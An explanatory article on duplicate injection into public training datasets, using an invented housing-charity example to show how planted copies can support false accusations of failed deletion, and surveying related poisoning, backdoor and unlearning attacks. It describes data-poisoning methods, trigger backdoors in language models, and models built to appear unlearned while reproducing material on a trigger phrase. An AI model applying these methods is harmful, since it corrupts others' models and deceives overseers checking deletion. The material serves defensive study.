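# Duplicate injection into public training datasets and its consequences for model owners

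## Public datasets, repeated records and requests to delete

Duplicate injection means deliberately adding copies of existing records to a dataset that other people will use to train machine-learning models. The copies need not contain anything false or harmful. A problem arises when someone later asks the organisation that trained a model to delete the copies and whatever the model learned from them. The originals are still in the training data, so the model may behave much as it did before, and an organisation that complied in full can look as if it did nothing.

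Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Duplication*, a paper for the USENIX Security Symposium, describe how an adversary could bring this about on purpose. Their scenario has four steps:

1. The adversary copies some of the records in a public dataset, adds the copies to it, and uploads the result to a platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face.
2. A model owner downloads the dataset and trains a model on it.
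3. The adversary asks the owner to delete the copies and their influence on the model.
4. Once the owner has done so, the adversary tests the model, shows that it still responds to the copied records as before, and accuses the owner of not having deleted them.

The first three steps set up the accusation. Ye and colleagues expect the check to fail if the originals are still in the training set, and then "the adversary can claim that the model owner is dishonest". But the owner did delete the records named in the request, and the check detects other records with the same content.

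### The parties and the records

Four parties are involved, one of them usually without knowing it. The victim is the person or organisation whose records the adversary copies. The adversary makes the copies and later requests deletion. The dataset host is the platform that stores the dataset and lets others download it. The model owner is the person or organisation that trains a model on the dataset and is responsible for that model.

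Dataset hosts hold very large collections, and strangers can contribute to many of them. Hugging Face passed one million datasets in May 2026, according to AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026). Users can propose changes to someone else's dataset through a pull request, which is a suggested edit. Pull requests can be turned off in a repository's settings, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. An adversary can also upload an enlarged version of the whole dataset as a new one without asking the original's owner.

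Ye and colleagues write D_train for the training set, D_V for the victim records within it, and D_A for the copies that the adversary adds, one for each victim record. After the injection, the owner trains on D_train ∪ D_A. An owner who then deletes D_A is left with the original D_train, which still contains every victim record.

An invented case gives these letters some content. Suppose that a housing charity publishes 50,000 short messages from tenants, each with a label for its topic: repairs, rent arrears, eviction, deposits and so on. Names and addresses are gone, but the messages are personal all the same. One local advice office contributed 600 of them. An adversary copies those 600, puts the copies at the end of the file under new row numbers, and uploads the enlarged dataset. A software company downloads it and trains a model that sorts incoming messages by topic. The charity's 50,000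 messages are D_train, the advice office is the victim, its 600 messages are D_V and the 600 additions are D_A. The company is the model owner, and it has trained on 50,600 records, of which the planted copies make up about 1.2 percent. (Six hundred is also the number of records that Ye and colleagues deleted in their basic experiments, before they raised it to 2,000.)

The adversary must be able to add records to a dataset, and later to send the model inputs and read its answers. It does not need access to the company's computers or the advice office's originals. The attack also depends on the company choosing the enlarged version, training on it without removing the repeats, and taking deletion requests seriously. Ye and colleagues do not discuss how the adversary would establish a right to request deletion, which might be the first thing a real owner would ask.

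They also apply the idea to two other kinds of training, for a different purpose. In federated learning, many participants train one shared model without pooling their data, and a malicious participant submits imitations of the shared model as its own contribution. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by acting in simulated environments, and the adversary copies an environment. In both cases, the adversary hopes that the deletion itself will do damage, regardless of anyone's honesty, by wrecking the shared model or making the trained agent perform badly in the victim's environment.

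### Training on repeated records

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on the dataset. The company's program feeds the model a message, compares the predicted topic with the label, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this for all 50,600 messages, usually several times. After training on enough messages about dripping taps that are labelled "repairs", the model will probably give a message about a burst pipe the same label, even if no message in the file mentions burst pipes.

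Deleting a message from a trained model is hard because the model has no separate row for it. Shrishak (2025) explains the problem in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, a report commissioned by the European Data Protection Board. Each update starts from parameters shaped by all the earlier updates, so one record affects every later update, and nobody can say in detail how a given record changed the parameters of a deep neural network. A message that appears twice in the file changes the parameters twice, and if the company removes one copy and retrains, the other still has its effect.

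An exact duplicate is identical to its original byte for byte, or becomes identical after simple normalisation such as ignoring capitals and stray spaces. "My boiler is broken" and "my boiler is broken" are exact duplicates. A near-duplicate differs on the surface but affects the model in much the same way as the original. "The boiler has packed up" might be a near-duplicate here. Ye and colleagues put the condition as d(F(x_A), F(x_V)) < δ, where x_A is a planted copy, x_V is its original, F is the model, d is a distance between two outputs and δ is a threshold fixed in advance. The condition compares the model's responses to the two records, so the records themselves can look quite different to a human reader. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, instead treat records as similar if a clustering algorithm groups them closely together. They concede that similarity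 is hard to define exactly.

Most repetition is probably innocent, so a repeated record is weak evidence of an adversary. Forty tenants in one tower block may all write about the same lift. Ye and colleagues mention that developers of image models sometimes add rotated or rescaled versions of their own pictures because this improves training.

Deduplication means finding repeated records in a dataset and removing some or all of them. If the adversary copied the 600 messages unchanged, a program that compares rows will find every pair, and the company can keep one message from each pair and train on 50,000 messages. The program won't find any of the copies if the adversary paraphrased them.

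### Deleting a record from a trained model

A deletion request is a demand that the owner remove a record and its influence on a trained model. European data-protection law, for example, gives people a right to erasure. Shrishak treats deleting the training data and deleting its influence on the model as separate tasks, both of which the owner must do. If a tenant asks the company to delete her message about mould, finding and erasing the row takes a few minutes but does not change the model.

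The second half is unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training set. The usual standard is retraining from scratch. The company discards its model, takes the mould message out of the file and trains a new model on the other 50,599. Shrishak considers this an effective way to honour an erasure request if the owner still has the training data and can afford the computing time. The housing company probably can, because its model is small. Retraining a large model is often prohibitively expensive, and *The Unseen Threat* (2026) makes the same point about retraining for every request.

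*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, reserves the term "exact unlearning" for methods that produce a model whose parameters are indistinguishable from those of a model never trained on the deleted records. Training is partly random, for instance because the program shuffles the messages, so two runs on the same file can produce different models. Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model therefore shows little, and a fair comparison uses the range of models that each method could produce.

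Approximate unlearning edits the existing model to imitate retraining with less computation. One crude way is to add random noise to the parameters. Enough noise removes all trace of the mould message, but it also degrades what the model learned from all the other messages. Another way is relabelling, in which the owner trains the model a little further on the unwanted record with a wrong label, so that the model now classifies the message about mould under "deposits". In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) write that exact methods give stronger privacy guarantees than approximate ones but need more computation.

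When a dataset contains copies, the way we define the goal of unlearning matters a good deal. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) defines it as an output close to what retraining without the deleted records would give. The housing company can meet this definition by deleting the 600 planted copies and retraining on the remaining 50,000 messages, which gives it the kind of model it would have had without the adversary.

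Xu and colleagues insist on a stricter reading, on which unlearning has to remove a record's influence and not just the record. If similar records stay behind, they argue, part of that influence stays with them. The argument uses mutual information, written I(x; M), which measures how much one can find out about a model M from a record x, or the other way round. For two records x_i and x_j they write

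I(x_j; M) = I(x_j; M | x_i) + I(x_j; x_i; M).

The first term on the right is what x_j adds for someone who already has x_i, and the second is what the two records share. If the shared part is greater than zero, the influences of the two records overlap, and deleting one leaves the overlap in place. Xu and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that the shared part is greater than zero for similar records. The assumption looks safe for exact duplicates. A copy adds nothing for someone who has the original, so the first term is zero and all of the influence is shared.

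By this stricter measure the company fails, because the advice office's 600 messages are still in the file. But the algebra only establishes that there is an overlap, not that the company ought to remove it. The advice office never asked for its messages to be deleted, and a rule that made the company erase them at a stranger's request would give the stranger power over other people's data. The adversary benefits because the company follows one reading, while whoever hears the accusation is likely to judge by the other.

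### Testing what is left

To accuse the company, the adversary needs a way to test its model. Membership inference means guessing from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training set. Vassilev and colleagues describe a simple and widely used version. Training reduces a model's error on its training records, so the tester measures the error on the record in question and guesses "member" if it falls below a fixed threshold. For example, if the company's model gives "repairs" a probability of 99 percent for one boiler message, but around 80 percent for similar messages that were never in the file, the first message was probably in the file. A correct guess can itself be a breach of privacy. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a medical study of people with a rare disease, where being in the data reveals something about a patient's health.

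Ye and colleagues do not trust this method to confirm a deletion, because in a well-trained model the difference between members and non-members is often too slight to detect. Planted copies create a further problem that a more accurate test would not solve. If the company deletes row 50,231 but keeps row 8,114, which contains the same words, a tester who enters those words is checking for both rows at once. The correct result is still "member", because row 8,114 remains in the training data.

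A marker (also called a "trigger" in the literature) gives a clearer signal. It is a pattern that someone adds to records so that a model trained on them responds in a recognisable way. In images it can be a small square of white pixels. In the housing data it could be the words "violet teaspoon" at the end of a few hundred messages, all labelled "parking". A model trained on enough of them will file any message containing "violet teaspoon" under parking. If it still does so after a deletion, the marker still influences it.

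Ye and colleagues use markers in this way to measure whether a deletion worked. They count how often the model puts marked records into the chosen class, and they expect this to happen less often after a successful deletion. They put the same marker into the victim records and the planted copies to keep the comparison clean. This is easy in a laboratory, but an adversary who can only add records cannot mark the advice office's originals. In a real dispute, the originals would have to contain the marker already, or the adversary would have to have supplied them as well as the copies.

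### What the owner has to decide

Before any request arrives, the company has to judge how serious the threat is for a dataset like this one, which depends on who could have added records and how much harm a false accusation would do. Before training, it also has to decide whether to look for repeated messages, and whether to keep both copies, drop one or drop both. After training, it has to find out whether the messages that appeared twice are easier to detect or extract than the rest, a risk that falls on the tenants who wrote them even if nobody complains.

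Then someone sends in a list of 600 messages and asks the company to delete them. The company has to decide whether this person has any claim to them. It could refuse; Ye and colleagues at first assume that an owner who recognises the records as duplicates will ignore the request. It could delete only the 600 planted copies, or all 1,200 messages, including the advice office's originals. If it deletes any, it has to choose between retraining and an approximate method. It then has to convince someone, perhaps a regulator or the adversary, that it carried out the deletion, even though the model may still sort those 600 messages as well as before.

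## How planted copies spread from one dataset to many models

Other people besides the housing company will probably download the enlarged file. They may train on it, merge it into a bigger collection or publish a filtered version, and the 600 planted copies will carry over unless their own processing removes them. Ye and colleagues point out that any model owner who trains on such a dataset is exposed to the deletion request, so the adversary can start the same dispute at many companies with one upload, including some that have never heard of the charity.

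### How the copies get in

The adversary can publish a new dataset, publish an altered version of a known one, or persuade a known dataset's maintainers to accept an addition, and this choice determines who has a chance to notice the planted copies.

Suppose the adversary opens a new account and publishes a collection of customer messages that includes the charity's 50,000 messages and the 600 copies. Datasets on Hugging Face are normally stored in repositories built on Git, a version-control system that records each change as a "commit" with an author and a date. Visitors can read this history and compare versions. But this dataset's history starts with the finished file, so no separate commit adds the 600 rows. Only someone who knows the charity's data well could spot them, and that person has no reason to look at this dataset.

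An altered re-upload has the same empty history, but it can be compared with the original. The re-upload has 50,600 rows and the original has 50,000. The uploader could have made the totals match by dropping 600 unrelated messages, so a careful comparison has to check the contents.

A contribution to the charity's own repository leaves the best record. According to Hugging Face's *Pull requests and Discussions*, proposed changes go to a separate reference in the source repository, which a clone does not fetch by default. The housing company therefore does not receive an unaccepted proposal through an ordinary clone. The charity's staff can review the changed files before deciding. If they accept 600 old messages as new ones, the commit history still shows when the rows were added and which account sent them. An adversary who wants to stay unnoticed would probably prefer a re-upload.

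Hugging Face also offers Storage Buckets, which don't keep earlier versions of files when the owner overwrites them. A dataset in a bucket could gain 600 rows overnight, and a later visitor would have nothing to compare it with.

One anonymous first-person account suggests that people will download a stranger's dataset. Vechron's *I poisoned a Hugging Face dataset and it stayed up* (2026) describes a dataset of 1,050 Python snippets, 50 of which contained a deliberate security flaw. The author copied the structure, description and tags of a popular dataset, cited the original, and described the new one as filtered and deduplicated. The download counter reached 2,400 between October 2025 and March 2026, with 720 downloads in January.

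The story has only one source, and at least one detail looks wrong. The author says they found no way to preview rows before loading a dataset, but Hugging Face's Data Studio shows a dataset's contents in the browser. The author also doesn't know whether anyone trained a model on the file, and the 2,400 downloads may have come from fewer people. Still, the part that matters for planted copies is easy to believe, because anyone can copy a known dataset's description. An adversary can also write "deduplicated" on the page, and a hurried downloader might then skip the check that would have found the copies.

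### Forks, merges and filtered versions

Once the enlarged dataset is public, other people can copy it. They can fork it, which makes a copy of the repository that the host keeps linked to the original, or mirror it, which means re-uploading it independently. Perhaps more often, someone combines rows from several datasets and publishes the result under a new name.

*Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often datasets are built from other datasets. It started with 83 popular text datasets for post-training, the stage at which developers adapt a general language model to particular uses. Software agents built on language models read each dataset's documentation, identified the datasets it came from, and repeated the process for those. The initial 83 led to 430 datasets connected by 971 inheritance links. *OpenDataArena* (2025) also describes post-training datasets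 as densely interconnected through reuse, with little made from scratch.

This merging creates duplicates even without an adversary. Li and colleagues found that 17 of the 83 datasets had more than 1 percent redundancy. One of them, open-instruct-v1, had 46.48 percent because it combined overlapping collections. The count included only rows whose instruction, input and output all matched exactly, so it missed any paraphrased repeats.

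The same accident could add to the duplication the adversary caused. Suppose that someone building a customer-service collection mistakes the charity's original and the enlarged re-upload for separate sources and merges them. The merged collection has 100,600 housing messages. Most appear twice, but the advice office's 600 appear three times, once from the charity's file and twice from the adversary's. If a model owner trains on this collection and later deletes the 600 planted copies, each of the advice office's messages still appears twice.

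Rows can also pass through several datasets without the final dataset's makers knowing about them. Caco-1.3M, a training set, contains 37.95 percent of the problems in the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH, although its makers did not add the benchmark themselves. Li and colleagues traced the problems to two other datasets that Caco-1.3M had drawn on. Dataset builders have a strong reason to keep benchmark problems out of training data, because a model that has seen the questions gets a misleading score, but they don't look for planted copies such as 600 messages about boilers.

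Leaked credentials provide a larger measurement. A password or access key is a distinctive string that software can search for, so its spread is fairly easy to follow. Ayrey, in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, reports on a scan by Truffle Security, a company that makes software for finding leaked keys. The scan covered the public datasets on Hugging Face, roughly 815,000 repositories, of which about 670,000 finished cleanly. It found 221,303 different credentials that still worked:

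- 44 percent of them were in more than one dataset, and 19,380 were in ten or more.
- Two near-identical re-uploads of a code dataset called stack-edu had all 19,977 of their keys in common.
- One key, which somebody had pasted into a ChatGPT conversation, entered a public collection of chat logs and ended up in 1,131 datasets.

A planted housing message would probably spread less widely than these keys did. Of the keys in ten or more datasets, 99.3 percent had passed through a few huge scraped collections, such as The Stack, which gathers public code. A housing charity's file is not reused that widely. The same key can also appear in two different documents, so keys may spread further than whole rows do. But the scan shows that a record can reach a great many datasets once it is in a popular source.

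Ayrey adds that people who deduplicate or filter a collection then republish the same keys. This is expected, since deduplication normally keeps one copy of everything. But removing the repeats is enough to stop an attack that uses planted copies, unless the adversary paraphrased them. A derivative dataset can even introduce paraphrases by accident, because some dataset builders have a language model reword every row, which might turn two identical messages into different ones.

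Some of the record of a file's origin is lost as the data spreads. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) describes The Stack v3, a snapshot of 224 million public GitHub repositories that includes only each repository's default branch at the time of the crawl, without the commit history. If the charity had kept its messages on GitHub and accepted the 600 copies there, the commit would identify the account that sent them. Someone who found the same file in such a snapshot would see only when it last changed.

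Publishers' own documentation is patchy as well. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) examined the metadata of 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face and found that 12.9 percent specified a task and 10.2 percent a language. It did not count how many listed their sources, but a publisher who leaves out the language may well leave out the sources too. Li and colleagues concede that their method cannot recover a link that the creator failed to report or chose to hide. The method therefore works well for tracing honest reuse but badly for tracing someone who plants copies and hides their source, which is the case model owners would most like to trace.

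### From datasets to models

The housing company can inspect every row before training begins, but afterwards it has only the model's parameters. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) contrasts trained models with ordinary files such as scripts, which people can read and compare line by line. Nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its parameters. A checksum can confirm that two people have the same model file, but not how it was produced.

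Other developers may then fine-tune the trained model, which means training it further on new data. Suppose a letting agency downloads the housing company's model and fine-tunes it on 2,000 messages of its own. The planted copies helped shape the parameters the agency started with, and some of their influence probably remains. But the agency never had the 50,600 messages, so if the adversary writes to it, the agency cannot look up the planted rows, delete them or retrain without them. It can only ask the housing company for help or stop using the model.

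Model reuse is common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) arranges 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees that grow from base models. Warnings do not seem to stop people from reusing a model. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) followed 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe. Of these, 3,757 still appeared in code across more than 5,000 GitHub repositories, and developers had fine-tuned 419 further models from flagged ones. The researchers found no sign, in the recurring code patterns they examined, that developers checked where a model came from.

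The flaws in that study included harmful code hidden in model files, which a scanner can look for. The effect of 600 repeated messages is much harder to detect. The study also did not test whether the influence of a repeated record survives fine-tuning, so the letting agency's exposure is only a reasonable guess.

Counting the affected models would be difficult even with the host's help. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) collected the metadata of 2,556,240 model repositories and 810,087 dataset repositories on Hugging Face, along with about a million Spaces (small hosted applications). It could link a Space to a dataset only if the Space's publisher had listed the dataset. A model that a company trains privately and never publishes would not appear in such a count.

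### Taking the dataset down

Suppose the charity finds the enlarged dataset and wants it removed. On GitHub, deleting a public repository does not delete its public forks. GitHub explains that an active public fork becomes the new "upstream" repository, from which the remaining forks descend. If the owner makes the repository private instead, its public forks stay public in a separate network. GitHub also cannot delete copies on people's own computers. It warns in *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility?* that local clones of a private repository remain even after their holder loses access to it.

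On Hugging Face, contributors do not need forks, but anyone can download a dataset and upload it again under another name. The charity would have to find and report each re-upload. In an account published by Vechron, Hugging Face removed the poisoned dataset within 48 hours of the author's report. When the author asked whether it could notify the people who had downloaded the file, Hugging Face replied that it had no mechanism for doing so. The dataset's page then returned an error, so a downloader who went back for the description, upload date or account name would have found nothing. A takedown can therefore destroy evidence that a model owner needs later.

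The housing company's downloaded file and its trained model stay as they were. The same problem has come up with far worse material. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples that developers had used for Stable Diffusion and many other image generators. Nobody could produce a full list of the models derived from it.

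Unlike a tenant's message about mould, a leaked key can be revoked by the service that issued it. Every copy in every dataset then becomes a harmless string, which is why Ayrey recommends replacing keys over trying to hide them.

### Real cases

There appears to be no documented real case of duplicate injection aimed at a deletion request. Ye and colleagues introduce it as a new kind of attack and illustrate it with a hypothetical upload. In the Vechron account, the writer planted flawed code and was not trying to provoke a dispute over deletion. The repeated rows that Li and colleagues found look like the result of careless merging. In July 2026 an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, but the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces.

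The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. The request would look like any other complaint to the company that receives it, and a company accused of ignoring a deletion request has little reason to publicise the accusation. Another, less worrying explanation is that a lot has to go right for the adversary.

### What has to go right for the adversary

The accusation against the housing company works only if all five of these conditions hold:

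1. **The copies survive filtering.** If the company, or anyone who handled the file before it, removes the repeats, there are no extra copies left to ask about.
2. **The model trains on them.** Downloading the file is not enough. If the company stored the enlarged version but trained on the charity's original, it can truthfully answer that the planted rows were never used. Training on a random sample gives much less protection, since half of the file would still contain about 300 of the copies.
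3. **The adversary can find this out.** The company might list the dataset in its public documentation, or confirm its use in a polite reply to the request. If it does neither, the adversary may not know whom to accuse.
4. **The company accepts deletion requests.** An owner who never carried out a deletion cannot have botched one. If the company first asks for evidence of a right to these messages, the adversary has to explain a claim to 600 messages that other people wrote.
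5. **The adversary can query the model afterwards.** If the model only sorts the company's own post and outsiders cannot send it messages, the adversary has no test result to show anyone.

Secrecy about training data is a poor defence, because the adversary can send the same letter to every company that sorts tenants' messages and wait to see which reports a deletion. Secrecy also deprives honest users of information they may need. Refusing all deletion requests would stop the adversary, but it would also turn away tenants with a genuine right to erasure. Restricting access works for an internal tool, but if the company sells its model as a service, the adversary can become a customer. Hiding the model's probabilities would not help much, since a test with a marker needs only the predicted topic.

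Removing the copies before training looks like the best place to break the chain. It also reduces the privacy risk to the tenants.

### Records to keep from the start

A company that wants to remove the copies, or answer a request about them later, needs to know exactly what it trained on. Three habits help, and they take little effort if the company starts them on the day it downloads the dataset.

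The first is to pin a revision. Each commit in a Git repository has its own identifier, which the company can record and use to load that version every time instead of the latest one. If the charity accepts 600 doubtful rows next month, they won't enter the company's next training run. For data the company holds itself, Cesarano and Monperrus mention DVC and lakeFS, two tools that create fixed snapshots of a dataset. Pinning doesn't remove rows that were already there, so a company that pins the enlarged re-upload will still train on the planted copies.

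The company should also store hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing a single character of the file changes the hash. With a hash of the whole dataset, the company can check years later that an archived file is the one it downloaded, even if the host has removed the page. Hashes of single items matter most for datasets that are lists of web addresses, because whoever controls an address can change the content there after the curators have looked at it. Two people who use the same list may then download different data.

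Finally, each row needs a record of its source: the dataset, the revision, its position, the download date and a hash of the text. Row 8,114 and row 50,231 of the enlarged file contain the same message, and the company downloaded both from the same upload on the same day, so their immediate source does not tell them apart. The company has to compare the file with the charity's original, which ends at row 50,000 and so has a counterpart for row 8,114 but not for row 50,231. If the adversary had shuffled the rows, their positions would be useless, but the company could still see that the message appears once in the original and twice in the re-upload. It should make this comparison while both datasets are still online.

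No standard format does all of this. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that existing schemes for certifying where software came from, such as SLSA and in-toto, cannot represent the history of an AI system, in which one product derives from several others made by different organisations. The housing company would need its own table. A table for 50,600 rows is a small file, and it can leave out the messages themselves, so the company can keep most of it when a message has to be deleted. The hashes need some care, since anyone who guesses the wording of a short message can hash the guess and see whether it matches.

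When the company merges two identical rows, it should keep both source labels in the table. Otherwise the remaining row might carry only the planted copy's label, and the company could delete the advice office's last copy at the adversary's request.

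## How duplicate injection differs from classic poisoning

With good source records, the housing company can identify the 600 rows that somebody added to the charity's file. Its security staff might then treat those rows as poison. Data poisoning means adding or altering training records so that the resulting model does something its owner doesn't want. Many defences against it look for records that are wrong or strange, but a copied message about a boiler is neither wrong nor strange.

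### Three kinds of classic poisoning

The crudest kind of poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy. An adversary might add a few thousand randomly labeled tenant messages to the training data, which makes the model worse at sorting all messages. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021), in *Hard to Forget*, call these availability attacks.

A targeted attack makes the model commit one error chosen by the attacker. For example, a landlord might want the model to file a tenant's complaint about an eviction under "parking", where nobody will read it for weeks. The landlord adds messages to the training data whose wording pushes the model towards that mistake. These messages can all be correctly labeled, in which case researchers call the attack "clean-label". The model still sorts almost everything else as before, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal the attack.

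The remaining kind of classic poisoning, usually called a backdoor, plants a hidden response to a marker such as "violet teaspoon". The model works normally until someone types the marker.

Deletion is a standard remedy for classic poisoning. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey, describes how an owner can clean a poisoned model by unlearning the harmful records. In duplicate injection, however, the adversary wants the owner to delete the added records.

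The table compares classic poisoning with duplicate injection in its plain form, where the copies contain no marker.

| | Lowering accuracy | Forcing one error | Hidden response to a marker | Duplicate injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the added record contains** | Misleading content or a misleading label | Ordinary-looking content, slightly altered | Ordinary content plus a marker | The content of an existing record, exact or altered |
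| **Is the label correct?** | Often not | It can be | It can be | Yes, the same as the original's |
| **When harm occurs** | As soon as people use the model | When the chosen input arrives | When someone enters the marker | After the deletion; any privacy harm can come earlier |
| **Is a second step needed?** | No | No, if the chosen input arrives anyway | Yes, entering the marker | Yes, a deletion request and then a test |
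| **What a filter for odd records would see** | Labels that don't fit the content | Often nothing | A recurring pattern, unless the adversary hides it well | Nothing odd in any single record |
| **Who is harmed** | The owner and all users | Whoever depends on that one answer | Whoever depends on answers to marked inputs | The owner, through a false accusation; perhaps the people behind the victim records |

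Some other added records look as clean as planted copies do. Marchant and colleagues note that poisoned records are very hard to detect when the adversary makes only small changes to genuine ones. *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* (2024) examined an attack that harms the model when the owner unlearns harmless but informative images. None of the passive detectors in its tests, which look for poison in the training data, could identify those images. Exact copies are easier to find than either kind, provided the company compares rows with one another rather than only looking for rows that seem odd.

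### Whether a copy is poison

Ye and colleagues describe poisoning as adding malicious samples, often to deceive the model during training. They argue that redundancy is not in itself poison, since it can be accidental or even useful, as with rotated pictures.

This seems right about the rows themselves. If a fault in the charity's web form had saved the same 600 messages twice, the file could be identical to the adversary's, and the company would train the same model on it. The cases differ in what the adversary intends and later requests, and inspecting the file can't reveal either. Whether duplicate injection counts as poisoning therefore depends on whether we define poisoning by the content of the records or by the purpose of whoever added them. The company can remove the repeats before training in both cases, without settling this question.

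The argument is weaker for the near-duplicates that Ye and colleagues made themselves. A developer who rotates a picture of a cat wants the model to recognise cats at any angle. Ye and colleagues instead wanted their copies to get past the owner's deduplication filter, so they trained software to change each image as much as possible while keeping the features that a model extracts from it almost the same. Although the labels stay correct, this is hard to tell apart from "strategically injecting malicious samples", their own description of poisoning. Copies with deliberately wrong labels, which an adversary can use to make private records leak more, are poison by any definition.

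The researchers' strongest experiment also uses a marker, a tool of classic poisoning, which they put in both sets of records. After they deleted the planted copies and retrained from scratch, the new model still responded to the marker almost every time.

But anyone familiar with backdoors would have expected this result. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) studied owners who have found only some of the marked records in their data. If such an owner deletes those records and retrains, the remaining ones teach the new model the same hidden response. In Schoepf's tests, full retraining removed 40.68 percent of the poison, while a method designed for incomplete knowledge of the poison removed 93.72 percent. An owner who deletes the planted copies but keeps marked originals is in much the same position, except that this owner may know about the originals and keep them deliberately.

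The experiment therefore shows that a marker survives if enough marked records survive. It is weaker evidence about 600 ordinary messages from tenants, which contain no marker. For those, the adversary has to rely on the model's accuracy or confidence on the copied messages, and an honestly trained model may do well on them simply because it sorts messages well. Plain copying is not poisoning in the usual sense, but the most convincing demonstration of its effects depends on marked originals.

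### Attacks that use a deletion request

In several other attacks, the adversary also contributes records first and later asks the owner to delete some of them. These attacks differ in what the deletion request does.

In the attack that Marchant and colleagues describe, the request runs up the owner's computing bill. The target is certified unlearning, which edits a model quickly and guarantees mathematically that the result is close to retraining. For any set T of possible models, the guarantee is

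P(edited model is in T) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model is in T) + δ,

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are small, an observer can hardly tell which of the two procedures the owner used. Each quick edit leaves a small error, however. The method keeps a running upper bound on the total error, and once this bound passes a fixed limit, the owner has to retrain from scratch and start counting again. The adversary contributes slightly altered records whose deletion shifts the parameters unusually far, so the bound reaches the limit sooner.

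On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the owner could handle about 72 ordinary deletions before having to retrain, but only 18.5 of the adversary's. Across four datasets, the attack reduced that number by 67 to 94 percent, while the model's accuracy before the deletions hardly changed. Retraining can take about a thousand times as long as a quick edit. However, the experiments used only simple linear models, and the attack doesn't slow down an owner who already retrains for every request.

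Deleting a copied message about a boiler should shift the parameters about as far as deleting any other message, or perhaps less, because an identical message stays in the file. Deleting a planted copy therefore doesn't take an unusual amount of computation. But at the ordinary MNIST rate, 600 separate requests would force about eight full retrainings, so the company should handle them as one batch.

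*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack in which a deletion request activates the poison. The adversary adds some records that push the model towards an error and others, called camouflage, that cancel their effect. A model trained on both behaves almost normally. The adversary then asks the owner to delete the camouflage, and the poison takes effect. The aim is to make an image classifier misclassify one particular picture, and the poisoned images have correct labels.

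Later work applies the same idea to markers. In *ReVeil* (2025), the adversary can prepare both groups of records without access to the owner's model. The owner checks for poisoning before release, while the camouflage is still in place, and the deletion requests come afterwards. *BadFU* (2025) extends the method to federated learning, and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) applies the method using correctly labelled backdoor records. In *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), the adversary adds records and then has them deleted to attack graph neural networks, which learn from linked records. The paper also mentions attacks in which the adversary requests the deletion of data that was never in the training set.

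A camouflage attack works because the deletion succeeds. Retraining from scratch doesn't help, since the new model learns from the poison without the camouflage. In duplicate injection, the deletion appears to fail because the model behaves much as it did before. The company could compare its model's answers before and after a deletion, and a sudden change on unrelated messages would be a reason to suspect camouflage. This comparison could easily miss an attack that targets a single message or a marker the company doesn't know.

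Liu, Wang and colleagues show in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* that a deletion request can create a backdoor even if the adversary never contributed any poison. The adversary supplies honest records, then chooses which to have deleted and works out a marker to match. In a test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the adversary supplied 10 percent of the training images and requested the deletion of images amounting to 2.1 percent of the training set. Afterwards the marker worked 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent for a random marker with the same number of random deletions. Accuracy on normal images fell from 91.0 to 87.1 percent.

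In another version, the adversary marks between 0.5 and 1 percent of the training images in advance. The marker worked 23 to 37 percent of the time before the deletion and 45 to 86 percent afterwards, depending on how many images the adversary had marked and supplied.

Liu and colleagues tested the version of the attack without poison only on approximate unlearning, which changes the parameters in ways that an adversary can partly predict. Retraining from scratch would probably defeat it, because the new model would learn only from honest images. The planted copies also make up only 1.2 percent of the housing company's data, while the smallest share that Liu and colleagues gave their adversary was 10 percent. Still, someone who chooses which rows to delete has some influence over how an approximate method changes the model, which is a reason for the company to retrain if it can.

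The person carrying out the deletion can also be the attacker. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built language models that appear to have unlearned certain material but reproduce it when the prompt starts with a trigger phrase. A dishonest owner could release such a model and pass the usual checks, while the housing company could delete everything it promised and still fail them. Passing or failing these behavioural checks is therefore poor evidence of whether an owner is honest.

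### How many records an attack needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models get larger. Researchers had assumed that an adversary needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make very large models hard to poison. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a marker preceded gibberish to the training data, to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever the marker appeared.

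A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough to poison models of every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

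The backdoors were simple. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the response to the marker. Souly and colleagues did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant.

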